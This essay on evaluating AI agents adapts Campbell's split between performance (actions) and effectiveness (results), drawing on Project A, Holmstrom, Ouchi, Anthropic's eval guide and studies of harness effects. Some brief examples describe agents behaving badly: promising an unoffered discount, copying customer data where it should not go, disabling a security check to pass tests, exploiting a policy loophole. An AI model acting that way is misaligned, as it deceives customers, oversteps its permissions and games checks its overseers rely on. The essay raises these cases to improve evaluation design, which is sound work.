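# Scoring an AI agent's actions separately from their outcomes: Campbell's distinction between performance and effectiveness, and its limits

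## What Campbell separated, and why

In industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, job performance means the things a person does that serve an organisation's goals. Psychologists call the value of the results effectiveness, and they separate the two because results also depend on things the person does not control. The distinction comes mainly from John P. Campbell, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, who developed it while helping the US Army find out what good soldiers do.

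A salesperson's revenue, for example, depends partly on how hard and how well she works, including whether she calls the right firms, describes the product accurately and follows up. It also depends on her territory. If the largest employer in the district closes, her revenue falls however good her calls were, and a colleague who does very little in a rich district may still bring in the most. Ranking staff by revenue therefore reflects differences in their territories as well as in their work.

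The territory matters just as much when the seller is an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it send email, look up prices and enter orders. The price database may also return last year's price, or the mail server may drop a message. In a test, a second model may play the buyer, and the program that checks for the order may look in the wrong place. An agent can therefore do everything right and make no sale, and a score that counts only sales would rank it below an agent that made a sale after promising a discount the company does not offer.

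Campbell wrote about people, and no published method for evaluating agents seems to apply his distinction by name. Extending it to AI agents therefore rests on argument rather than established procedure, and the argument may well hold at one stage of an evaluation and fail at another.

### The criterion problem and Project A

Psychologists call a measure of success at work a criterion. An employer needs one to check whether a hiring test works, and for most of the twentieth century researchers used whatever was available, such as output or a supervisor's opinion. Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, write that until the 1980s virtually nobody tried to model what performance consists of. Researchers saw only a "criterion problem". They imagined an "ultimate criterion", an indicator of a person's total contribution to the organisation's goals, and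 looked for the available measure that came closest to it. Campbell and Wiernik say the ultimate criterion does not exist.

A single measure of performance is appealing because it would settle whom to hire, promote and pay. But an organization that uses a number because it is convenient also adopts the definition of good work that the number implies. Campbell's *Models of Measurement and Their Implications for Research* (1994) gives the example of a university that judges its departments by student credit hours per faculty member simply because it has the figure. The university thereby commits itself to the view that productive departments teach large classes cheaply, even if nobody there has ever argued for it.

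*Commenting on the "Great Debate"*, an article about ability testing, credits Toops with seeing part of the difficulty in 1944, when he recognised that performance has several dimensions, even in simple jobs. It also says that work psychologists still often define and measure their criteria poorly.

The US Army supplied the missing data, on a scale large enough to address the problem. Project A, begun in 1982, was meant to improve how the Army matched recruits to jobs in a system of 675,000 people. To learn whether its entrance tests picked out good soldiers, the Army first had to establish what good soldiers did. Campbell and Zook (1991) describe the work in *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel*. The researchers chose 19 occupations to represent more than 250 entry-level ones. In 1985 they gave 9,500 soldiers written tests of what they had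 learned in training and knew about their jobs, gave them hands-on tests of job tasks, and collected ratings of them. For a later cohort, they tested 49,000 recruits entering 21 occupations and gave about 11,000 of them further tests during their first tour of duty. Campbell and Wiernik, who describe two cohorts of 10,000, count over 100 separate indicators of performance for each job. They report measurements at the end of training, at the end of the first tour and near the end of the second, when the soldiers were leading others.

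With a hundred measures per soldier instead of one, a researcher can examine which measures rise and fall together, not only whether a test predicts them. The project used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a small set of proposed dimensions can reproduce the correlations among many measures. For first-tour soldiers, five dimensions did so: general soldiering skills, skills specific to the occupation, leadership and effort, personal discipline, and fitness together with military bearing. The same structure fitted different occupations and a cohort three years later. The dimensions also had partly different causes. Campbell and Zook report that temperament questionnaires improved the prediction of what soldiers "will do", as distinct from what they "can do". A single total would not show that a highly skilled soldier was badly disciplined.

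Few organisations have repeated the exercise. Campbell, McCloy and colleagues (2007) report in *U.S. Army Classification Research Panel* that the Army itself had struggled since the late 1980s to collect this kind of data for enough jobs. Measuring what people do is expensive, while sales figures are already on record.

### Performance, effectiveness and productivity

Campbell and Wiernik define performance as the actions people take that contribute to the organisation's goals. To apply this definition, someone must decide which actions bear on the goals, whether or not the job description mentions them, and someone must rate how well the person carries them out. Both judgements require goals specific enough to distinguish one action from another. "Making a profit" is too general. Employees may work out for themselves which actions matter most, but the people the organisation has empowered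 to decide must endorse the choice. Similarly, nobody can judge whether a message from the AI sales agent was good until the operator says whether honest quoting and next year's business are among the goals.

Much of what people do at work falls outside Campbell's definition of performance. *Productive Behavior in Organizations*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1977 study in which enlisted soldiers spent less than half their working time on tasks in their job descriptions. Some activity outside a job description, such as helping a colleague, may serve the organisation's goals and so count as performance, but talking about last night's game does not.

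Campbell counts mental products such as an answer or a decision as actions, provided the individual controls them, and the list of management actions in Campbell and Wiernik begins with making sound and timely decisions. This makes the definition easier to apply to a language model, whose work may consist entirely of text. Campbell and Wiernik count effort only when it takes the form of observable actions, such as working extra hours or taking on additional tasks, so trying hard is not enough by itself.

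In *Job Performance*, Sonnentag, Volmer and Spychala define effectiveness as the evaluation of the results of performance, such as the financial value of sales. They imagine a car dealer who presents a car excellently but sells few because demand for that type of car is low, and a teacher who gives an excellent statistics lesson but whose students learn nothing because they lack the motivation or ability. They say that actions and results normally go together but do not overlap completely, because results also depend on factors that do not affect the actions.

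Productivity is effectiveness divided by the cost of achieving it. If two salespeople earn the same commissions, *Productive Behavior in Organizations* counts the one who spends less to earn them as more productive. For an AI agent, the cost would include computing, fees for outside services and the time of any person who checks the work. The chapter also defines utility as the value an organisation places on a given level of performance, effectiveness or productivity. For example, a superb teacher at a research university may fail to get tenure because the university values research more than teaching.

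The distinction matters because researchers confuse the terms. According to the same chapter, many studies that claim to predict performance actually predict effectiveness or productivity. People have less control over these than over their performance, so the studies explain differences between employees poorly and may draw the wrong conclusions about their causes. Not everyone accepts Campbell's usage, and some researchers prefer to assess results rather than behaviour.

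### Eight components, three determinants

Campbell did not think that performance was one thing, and the 1994 chapter divides it into eight components:

- proficiency in the tasks specific to the job
- proficiency in tasks common to many jobs in the organisation
- written and oral communication
- demonstrating effort
- maintaining personal discipline, which means avoiding such things as rule-breaking and excessive absence
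- helping colleagues and the team
- supervision and leadership
- management and administration

Few jobs call for all eight components. According to *Productive Behavior in Organizations*, Campbell held that only job-specific proficiency, effort and discipline are major parts of every job. The later version in Campbell and Wiernik also has eight components, divided somewhat differently. One technical component replaces the two kinds of task proficiency, counterproductive behaviour replaces discipline, and leadership and management are each split into one component for superiors and another for peers.

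The list applies surprisingly well to the sales agent. The agent could write clear, persuasive messages but quote the wrong price in them, give up after the first refusal, and copy the customer list somewhere it should not be. These are four different components, and an engineer would fix each differently.

Campbell kept the components apart from their causes, which he called determinants. His formula is

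PCᵢ = f(DK, PKS, M)

where PCᵢ is a person's level on component i. DK is declarative knowledge, or knowing facts, rules and what the task requires. PKS is procedural knowledge and skill, or being able to do it. M is motivation, which Campbell reduces to three choices: whether to perform at all, how much effort to spend, and how long to keep spending it. He says that the exact form of the function is unknown and perhaps unknowable, and he doubts that years spent looking for it would be of much use. He does commit himself to some constraints. Without a choice to perform there is no performance, so motivation is always a determinant, and some threshold of skill is necessary as well. Personality, training, pay and everything else can affect performance only by way of these three.

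Knowing the price list by heart is therefore not performance. Similarly, a test on the company's refund policy would measure one determinant of the sales agent's performance, and the agent might pass it and still grant refunds that the policy forbids. It is doubtful that a language model has anything that should be called motivation, but Campbell's three choices have visible counterparts in the agent's behavior: whether it starts the task, how many steps it devotes to it, and when it stops.

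A study by Paul Sackett and colleagues shows why motivation belongs in the formula. They gave supermarket checkout staff a standardised test of their job tasks and compared the scores with computer records of the same people doing the same tasks on the job. Both measures were highly reliable, yet the correlation between them was surprisingly low. The researchers attributed this to differences in effort, since everyone tries hard in a test but some people try harder than others on the job. Campbell concludes that the determinants a measurement includes should depend on its purpose. Differences in motivation should be kept out of a score meant to show whether a training course taught a skill, but included in one meant to show what the person contributes.

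### The rule about control

Campbell and Wiernik's basic tenet is that nobody should have to answer for factors that affect an outcome but that they cannot control. Campbell therefore accepts ratings by informed judges, standardised samples of the job and direct observation of people at work as measures of performance. He generally rules out measuring outcomes, because it equates performance with effectiveness. This excludes sales figures, defect counts and returns on investment if a significant part of their variation comes from factors outside the person's control.

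As an exception, Campbell grants that one can sometimes specify outcomes that are almost completely under the individual's control, and assess people on those. Campbell and Wiernik say more strongly that such an outcome measure is a performance measure. In golf, only a few professionals ever win a major tournament, and a win depends on how everybody else plays. But Campbell and Wiernik treat a player's score for the round as performance, although it is also a result in the ordinary sense. At the other extreme, mutual fund managers' results appear to have no reliability from one year to the next, so a good year is very weak evidence of good management.

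So whether a measure counts as performance depends on how much of its variation the individual controls, whether it records an action or the result of one. Control is a matter of degree, and Campbell gives no threshold for "almost completely", but some cases are clear. If an AI agent has to write a sorting function on an isolated machine with working tools, whether the function sorts correctly depends almost entirely on the agent, so a sound test of the function measures performance. The agent has much less control over whether a customer signs a contract. Most tasks that people now give to agents fall between these two.

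The formula f(DK, PKS, M) has no term for the territory. In a footnote to the figure that sets out the formula, Campbell acknowledges that situational effects, such as equipment quality, staff support or working conditions, can also produce differences in performance. He then assumes that they are constant, "experimentally, statistically, or judgementally".

Poor equipment changes what people do as well as the results they get. For example, a salesperson with a dead phone makes no calls. Looking only at actions and ignoring results therefore doesn't remove the effects of the situation, and an evaluator still needs some way to hold it constant.

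The footnote does not explain the three ways of holding the situation constant, but the sales case illustrates them. A company can do it experimentally by giving every salesperson the same territory, or by assigning territories at random so that the differences average out. It can do it statistically by letting the territories differ and then adjusting revenue for the differences, or judgementally by asking a supervisor who knows the districts to allow for a bad one. All three have counterparts for AI agents. An evaluator can run every agent in an identical copy of the environment, meaning everything the agent acts on or through that is not part of the system under assessment. The evaluator can also estimate how hard each task was and adjust the scores. Or someone can read the record and judge whether the agent had any better move available once the price database had failed. Nearly every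 way to separate an agent's actions from their results is one of these or a mixture of them.

### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Psychologists call a criterion contaminated when its scores vary because of something other than what it is meant to measure. A salesperson's territory, for example, contaminates revenue. Another chapter titled *Job Performance*, from an open textbook, lists pricing, competition and promotional campaigns as other things that affect revenue, and gives the example of a factory worker whose machine keeps breaking down. Campbell mentions scores that merely follow the business cycle, and he calls it counterproductive to evaluate people on contaminated measures.

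A score is deficient when it leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. In a case Campbell gives, a firm measures productivity as units produced per dollar of labour and then cuts wages, so measured productivity rises. If the wage cut also leads to more defects that quality control cannot detect, the measure misses a real loss. Revenue is also a deficient measure of selling, because a sale based on a lie adds as much to it as an honest one.

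Scores for actions can be contaminated, just as results can. Campbell and Wiernik list many things that may contaminate a rating of someone's behaviour, including how the rater gets on with the person, how much of the work the rater had the opportunity to see, and how much effort the rater puts in. Scoring actions instead of results therefore removes the influence of a salesperson's territory but introduces the influence of the rater. Scores for actions can also be deficient if the list of actions omits one that matters.

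### The vocabulary of agent evaluation

Engineers who test AI agents have their own terms, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the main ones. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and their results, and any recorded reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

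A grader is a program, model or person that assigns a score to a transcript or an outcome. The agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and a loop to act in. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. Psychology has no exact parallel, because a salesperson is still the same person when her company replaces her phone.

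In Campbell's terms, an agent's performance is its actions, which are in the transcript, and its effectiveness is the value someone places on the outcome. Campbell warned that directly observing people at work would need rather expensive recording techniques for most jobs and might prove impossible for complex ones. The transcript removes this obstacle because an agent's tool calls and messages pass through software that can record them at almost no cost, but somebody still has to judge them.

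The engineers' guide also includes the rule about control, without naming Campbell. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tests in which agents do technical work on a computer. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the grader looks in one particular place, an agent may fail "through no fault of its own". The omission in the task description distorts the outcome score for that trial, while the transcript would show a working script saved somewhere else.

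## Deciding whether actions or results should carry the score

Whether to count the script that the Terminal-Bench grader missed as a success depends on the purpose of the score. An engineer who wants to know whether the model can write such a script should give it credit. A company has good reason to care that the file was missing if its staff write equally vague instructions and its other programs look for files in fixed places.

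Work psychologists came to a similar view about measures for people. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), every criterion has drawbacks, and which one suits an organisation depends largely on why it is measuring. In *Performance measurement*, Connolly and Deutsch (1980) hold that an opinion of how well a system works depends on the judge's position, and they call the search for one true set of measures futile. They prefer to find out which groups have an interest in the system and which facts change each group's opinion of it.

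### What the score is for

Campbell and Wiernik list five purposes for assessing someone's performance: research, the legal defence of personnel decisions, high-stakes appraisal for promotion, pay or dismissal, feedback, and self-managed improvement. Research needs construct validity, which means that the measure captures the components of performance it is supposed to. Legal defence needs this too, but reliability, or how consistent the measurements are, is especially important. Fairness and transparency matter most in high-stakes appraisal, because both sides have a stake in the result. Feedback has to be concrete. Campbell and Wiernik advise against giving people overall evaluations as feedback, since these may draw their attention away from specific improvements and towards how they feel about themselves.

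The list leaves out buyers who simply want finished work, and a company choosing between two AI agents is roughly that kind of buyer. It pays for results on its own tasks, with its own tools, and should compare those results with what they cost. If one agent fails more often because it works badly with the company's old database, that is a reason to buy the other, whether or not the agent is at fault. Campbell's objection to holding people responsible for things they cannot control is much weaker here, because a company does not wrong a product by rejecting it. The company should still consider whether the results will recur after the purchase, since it cannot rely on results that came from good luck.

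Comparing models is closer to Campbell and Wiernik's research purpose. A laboratory that wants to know which of two models is better needs the difference in scores to come from the models. It can score results if both models had the same harness, tools and tasks. Otherwise it has to score what each model did, given the harness, tools and tasks it had.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to measure a model's usual performance or its best. Campbell and Wiernik call these typical and maximum performance, and cite a meta-analysis that estimates the correlation between them at 0.42, so a person's best work is only a moderate guide to their ordinary work. A buyer mostly needs to know a model's typical performance, while someone assessing whether it could carry out a cyberattack needs to know its maximum performance.

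A total score by itself is nearly useless for improving an agent. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two engineers at Google, describes developers who run a large benchmark, see the composite score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding small checks on observable actions, such as whether the agent asks a question or guesses when a request is underspecified, and whether it runs the validator after changing a build file and before declaring the work complete. In one example, the developer asks for the weather in Mountain View, and the test checks only that the agent searched the web. An agent that guessed the weather correctly without searching would fail. This is much like Campbell and Wiernik's advice on feedback, although Mullen and Gunderman also keep the large benchmarks to check the final result.

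Clearing an agent for risky work also requires looking closely at its actions, because serious failures may be too rare to appear in the results. An agent that causes a disaster in one trial out of a hundred has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred independent trials without one. But its transcripts may contain many near misses, such as deleting folders without checking for backups, which did no harm only because the backups happened to exist. The decision resembles Campbell and Wiernik's high-stakes appraisal, except that the people who most need protection from a mistake are usually not the ones being appraised.

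One agent may need several of these scores over time. Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with tasks the agent mostly fails, while regression tests check that it can still do what it used to do, so it should pass them nearly every time. A drop in a regression score is a useful warning even if nobody yet knows which action caused it.

### Performance defined as results

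Some psychologists disagree with Campbell and count results as performance. Bernardin and Beatty (1984) defined performance as the record of outcomes a person produces in a job over a given period. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (2000), include both the actions employees take and the outcomes they bring about, provided these contribute to the organisation's goals. So the car dealer who presents an excellent car that nobody wants has performed well by Campbell's definition and badly by Bernardin and Beatty's. By Viswesvaran and Ones's definition, the dealer has done well on actions but badly on outcomes.

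People who prefer to score results do not usually claim that results suit every job. Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014), in *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, give three conditions that favour results: the workers already have the necessary skills, their behaviour is obviously related to the results, and there are many ways to do the job right. They think a great many jobs in modern service industries meet these conditions, though farming and manufacturing may not fully do so. They also want results measured over a meaningful period, such as a quarter for a chief executive or two to three years for a management professor, so that nobody counts as a star because of a single exceptional result.

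The second condition brings their position closer to Campbell's than it looks from the definitions. If a worker's behaviour obviously drives the results, the worker controls them at least partly, and Campbell's exception allows an evaluator to use results that the worker controls almost completely. They disagree with Campbell mainly about how many jobs qualify for scoring by results.

### Whether a few people produce most of the results

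The best-known data in favor of scoring results come from O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*. They collected 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and counted results such as journal articles, award nominations, election wins and points scored. They tested whether each sample was closer to a normal distribution, in which most people cluster around the average, or a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extreme values. The Pareto distribution fit better in 186 samples, or 94%. Among the 490,185 researchers, about two thirds published less than the average, and the top 5% produced 26% of the output.

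O'Boyle and Aguinis argue that if a few people produce much of an organisation's output, measurement should focus more on finding them than on small differences among everyone else. They left out supervisors' ratings because organisations often train supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, so the ratings would look normally distributed whatever the employees had produced.

O'Boyle and Aguinis say the results they chose are largely under the individual's control, though they grant that even golfers influence each other. When they counted baseball errors, they compared players only with others in the same position, because a shortstop has more chances to make an error than a right fielder.

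Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) reply in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may come from the measures. They set out seven requirements a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about the distribution of performance, including that it must reflect behaviour and combine several behaviours. According to Campbell and Wiernik, Beck and colleagues then analysed several data sets that met the requirements, some of them from sport, and found that a normal curve fitted. They concluded that the earlier finding was largely a statistical artefact.

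The journal data look vulnerable to this criticism. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only people with at least one article in one of the top five journals in a field. This leaves out everyone who tried and failed to publish there, so the remaining data are bound to look lopsided. Their test also compared only two curves, and the better-fitting one could still fit badly. But requiring a measure to reflect behaviour settles part of the argument by definition, and someone who believes that performance consists of results has no reason to accept that requirement.

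Campbell and Wiernik's golf example does more to resolve the dispute, because it shows how both findings can be true of the same people. Golfers' tournament wins are very skewed, but their scores are much more symmetrical. A single stroke can decide who wins a tournament, so a small difference in play can become a very large difference in results.

A small difference in how accurately AI agents act can produce a large difference in their results. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, the agent cannot recover from a mistake, and mistakes are independent of each other. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 82% of such tasks, while one that does so 95% of the time completes about 36%. A gap of 4 percentage points per step becomes a gap of 46 points in task completion. The larger gap is the relevant one for a buyer who needs completed tasks, but an engineer who uses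 it to measure how differently the two agents behave will greatly overestimate the difference.

### Agents that find their own route

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic leans towards scoring results for a more practical reason. Test designers often want to check that an agent called certain tools in a certain order. Anthropic found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and it advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Aguinis and O'Boyle's condition about jobs that can be done well in many ways applies with some force here, because an agent may know thousands of software libraries that its evaluator has never used.

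Mullen and Gunderman agree about complex tasks. They would strictly check for a particular action only when a simple task has one best solution. For other tasks, they recommend what they call outcome-based checks, such as having a second model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully and safely. The second model has to read the steps to judge whether they were safe, so this check scores actions as well as results. It lets the agent choose its own steps but still evaluates whether they were acceptable, which seems a better reading of Anthropic's advice than ignoring the steps altogether.

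Anthropic's guide also describes a case in which the test's expected outcome was the problem. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had to handle a flight booking in a test from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although by Anthropic's account it had found a better solution for the user.

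A fixed outcome check can thus be as narrow as a fixed list of steps. Whoever writes the check has to anticipate every acceptable ending, and this check's designers did not anticipate what the model did. A grader that checks only the final state can't distinguish an ingenious solution from an ordinary mistake, because both differ from the expected state, so someone has to read the transcript to tell which it was.

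Even then, the model may not have deserved to pass. Its solution was better for the passenger, but the airline wrote the policy and might regard the loophole as an oversight that its agent should not exploit. Connolly and Deutsch would expect the passenger and the airline to judge the same conversation differently. Under Campbell's definition, the people empowered to set the organisation's goals would have to decide whether the model performed well. If the airline wants its agent to use every option that the written rules allow, the model performed well and should have passed. If it wants the agent to respect the purpose of the rules, the failing score may have been correct, but only by accident.

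Anthropic reports a clearer error in tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some tasks told the agent to optimise until it reached a stated score, but full marks required a higher one. Although the grader used only results, it gave lower marks to models that followed the instruction than to models that ignored it.

### What a result can reveal about an action

Economists have a different argument for counting results, one that doesn't require calling them performance. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considers an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries. The result *x*, such as a harvest, depends on the worker's effort *a* and on chance. The employer sees *x* and may also see another signal *y*, such as a weather report. Holmstrom asks when both sides benefit from making pay depend on *y* as well as *x*.

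He proves that *y* is worthless exactly when the probabilities can be split like this:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Here f is the probability (or probability density) of seeing *x* and *y* together, given effort *a*. On the right-hand side, the only factor that contains effort does not contain *y*, so once the employer knows *x*, learning *y* tells them nothing more about effort. If the probabilities do not split in this way, *y* has some value, however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use. This is the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) states it as the rule that a contract should include every signal that is informative about the agent's effort. The paper also derives a new condition for cases in which one of Holmstrom's mathematical shortcuts may fail.

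Holmstrom illustrates the principle with a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine will run. The machine can also break down because of a component he does not control. If the owner cannot tell which component failed, the running time is a noisy sign of the repairman's effort, but the best contract still uses it. If the owner can tell, the contract should use that information too, and pay the repairman more for the same running time when the fault lay outside his control. In the extreme case where a natural disaster destroys a crop, the loss gives no information about how hard the farm workers tried. Holmstrom says they should not be held responsible for it, beyond the share of the risk they would have carried anyway.

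The same reasoning applies to the AI sales agent. Suppose that careful agents make a sale in 60% of trials and careless ones in 40%, and that an evaluator who cannot see what the agent did starts with even odds that it is careful. One sale raises the probability that the agent is careful to 60%, and eight sales in ten independent trials raise it to about 92%. But if the price database was down throughout, so that no agent could have sold anything, the lack of sales leaves the odds even.

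Campbell's rule would generally exclude a seller's revenue. Holmstrom would keep it, give it only as much weight as it deserves as evidence of what the seller did, and add any information that helps explain it. They agree about the flood and the dead database, but disagree about an ordinary poor sales district, where the seller's work and the local economy both affect revenue.

The disagreement shrinks as actions become visible. Holmstrom's problem arises because the employer cannot observe effort, and he says an employer who could observe it would do best to base the contract on it directly. An evaluator with a transcript of an AI agent's actions might seem to be in that employer's position.

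A transcript shows which actions the agent took, but the reader may be unable to tell whether they were good. A change to forty lines of code can look sensible and still break another part of the program, and running the tests may be the easiest way to find out. The test results are then evidence about the quality of the action. An evaluator can use results this way and still accept Campbell's definition of performance, as long as the score gives the agent no credit for what the environment contributed.

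Part of Holmstrom's theory does not apply to AI agents. The worker in his model dislikes effort and risk, and much of the mathematics concerns how much risk the worker's pay should include. Nobody has to pay an AI agent extra for accepting an uncertain score. Eisenhardt (1985) points out in *Control* that if the worker does not mind risk, the choice between measuring behaviour and measuring outcomes depends only on which costs less to measure.

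### Ouchi's and Eisenhardt's conditions

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, bases the choice on whether anyone knows which steps lead to the desired result and whether anyone can measure that result. The answers give four cases, each with an example.

| | Somebody knows the right procedure | Nobody knows the right procedure |
|---|---|---|
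| **The result is easy to measure** | Measure actions or results (the Apollo moon programme) | Measure results (a fashion boutique) |
| **The result is hard to measure** | Measure actions (a tin-can factory) | Neither works well, so rely on selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

In the tin-can factory, a supervisor who sees every worker and machine following the right steps can tell that the cans are good without looking at them. Nobody can write down the steps that make a fashion buyer successful, but the boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses. A research laboratory can use neither method, because rules cannot guarantee a discovery and its value may take ten to fifty years to become clear. The company therefore chooses scientists whose long training has given them the right values, and hopes they succeed.

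The Apollo programme could have measured either actions or results, since engineers could specify every step and it was obvious whether the capsule had come back. Ouchi says that an organisation that can use either measure will choose the cheaper one. A single failure would have been prohibitively expensive, so the programme used hundreds of ground controllers to monitor every step. The same reasoning supports looking at an AI agent's actions when clearing it for risky work.

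Eisenhardt adds that organisations can buy information about behaviour, for example by employing more supervisors. She tested the combined theory in 54 shops in a shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area, treating a salary as a sign that the shop controlled its salespeople through their behaviour and a commission as a sign that it relied on results. The best predictor of how a shop paid was how far it could reduce selling to a routine. Shops tended to pay commission where customers needed a lot of individual help, which is difficult to prescribe or monitor. They tended to pay salaries if the manager could easily watch the staff, or if they were small firms for which commissions were expensive to administer. These factors, together with the uncertainty of the business, classified 83% of the shops correctly, compared with 61% for guessing that every shop paid a salary.

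Uncertainty was the weakest of the four predictors. Many of the shops paid commission to people who did not choose the goods, the prices or the advertising, and Eisenhardt concludes that people can be held responsible for results they do not fully control. This challenges Campbell's basic tenet only to a limited extent, because it comes from a single study of one kind of business and shows how shops choose to pay staff, not which measure best describes the staff's selling. A commission may be worth paying because it motivates staff, even if it measures their work badly.

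The work needed to judge an AI agent's recorded actions depends heavily on Ouchi's question of whether anyone knows the right procedure. A program can check thousands of transcripts for a required step, but if nobody knows which steps are right, an expert may have to read each one.

### A refund agent, a coding agent and a research agent

A refund agent belongs in the same category as the Apollo programme because both its actions and its results can be checked. An evaluator can compare the transcript with the company's written policy and check the database to see whether the customer got the money. Anthropic outlines a test of both. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, and at the end the ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. A second model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy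 it had looked up.

Actions should carry most of this score. If an agent refunds the right customer without checking their identity, the result is a corrupt success: the outcome is correct, but the agent broke a rule, and skipping the check next time may send money to a thief. The order of the steps also matters here, because an identity check can't prevent a wrong refund after the money has been sent. Anthropic's warning about rigid sequences applies to steps that merely reflect how the designer would have done the job. It is a poor reason to drop a step that the company would require even if the outcome were correct.

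Scoring actions also allows partial credit. Anthropic considers a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. A check of the refund database would give both agents zero.

A coding agent is more like the boutique. There are many ways to fix a bug, and a good programmer may not know in advance which files the agent should open, but tests can show whether the fix works. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problems reported in popular Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that worked before. Results should therefore carry the score for most coding tasks. But coding evaluations should follow the boutique's example and not rely on a single number. Anthropic says evaluators typically combine tests with a model's assessment of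 the code's overall quality. This helps because a program can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain.

The purpose of the score can change this answer. If the agent will work on a live banking system, the evaluator should also check whether it copied passwords into a log or switched off a security check to make the tests pass. Even without knowing the right procedure for fixing the bug, an evaluator can forbid some actions that are clearly wrong and let the agent decide the rest.

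A research agent comes closest to Ouchi's laboratory. Anthropic notes that what counts as a comprehensive or even correct report depends on context, that experts may disagree about it, and that the facts keep changing. An evaluator can directly check an answer about what a company earned last quarter. But a report on whether to buy the company may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have affected how the purchase turned out.

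Ouchi's solution for the laboratory was to choose people with the right training and values, but that offers little help to an evaluator who doesn't yet know whether the agent deserves such trust. Anthropic instead suggests combining several partial checks: whether the sources support the claims, whether the report includes the key facts, and whether the agent consulted authoritative sources or just the first ones it found. Only the last check is about the agent's actions; the other two are about its report. Anthropic also recommends frequently comparing a model's grades with those of human experts. When the experts disagree, even a precise score for the agent mostly reflects which expert the evaluator asked.

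## Drawing the line around what the agent controls

To apply Campbell's rule about control, an evaluator has to separate the worker from the surroundings. That line is obvious for a salesperson but less clear for an AI agent, because its instructions, memory and tools are all software that somebody could quickly replace, and any of them may change what the agent does.

Campbell wants differences in a score to be under the control of whoever is being scored, whether that is an individual or a unit. A department may therefore be responsible for a filing system that none of its clerks could have replaced. What an AI agent controls likewise depends on how much of the software the evaluator counts as the agent.

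### The model, the harness and the deployed system

The smallest unit an evaluator can score is the model alone, which takes in text and produces text. The next is the model with its harness, which is how *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent. The harness selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees, carries out the model's tool calls and ends the trial. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's outer boundary in the same place, excluding the environment and the criteria for success. The largest unit is the whole deployed system, which adds everything the company supplies, including the tools themselves, the databases, the permissions and any staff who approve the agent's work.

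Suppose the sales agent looks up prices with a tool whose description wrongly says that they include tax. The agent quotes a customer the price before tax, and the company has to pay the difference. An evaluator scoring the model alone should attribute this failure to the model's surroundings, because the model relied on a false statement that it had no reason to doubt. If the evaluator is scoring the model with its harness, the attribution depends on whether the harness's developer wrote the description or passed on a supplier's. If the evaluator is scoring the deployed system, the failure is internal, because the company connected the tool and never compared a quote with an invoice.

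| What affected the sale | Model alone | Model with harness | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading tool description | Outside | Inside if the harness's developer wrote it | Inside |
| An automatic rule for retrying failed calls | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| An unreliable payment service | Outside | Outside | Inside if the company chose the service |
| The customer's budget | Outside | Outside | Outside |

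The choice of unit can change a score a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four harnesses on the same tasks, with four attempts at each. On 45 software repairs, Kimi K2.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts in the Codex CLI harness and 49% in OpenCode. The harness could also change how models ranked. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 36% to 31% in Codex CLI but lost 32% to 63% in OpenCode. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a smaller gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on another software benchmark in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own.

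In some comparisons, the harness matters much less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by between 0 and 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The amount of text the models processed per solved task still differed by up to 40 times. The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi on simulated customer services instead of software repairs, its four scores lay within about four points of each other. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the harness will matter much for their task.

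A harness can also hide differences between models by doing their work for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark. The agent's task is to collect trade records from an unreliable simulated service, remove duplicates and submit the rest, but the original harness automatically retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. In one batch of trials, seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical data. On the published leaderboard, a script containing no language model scored 96.8, and two leading models scored 97.5.

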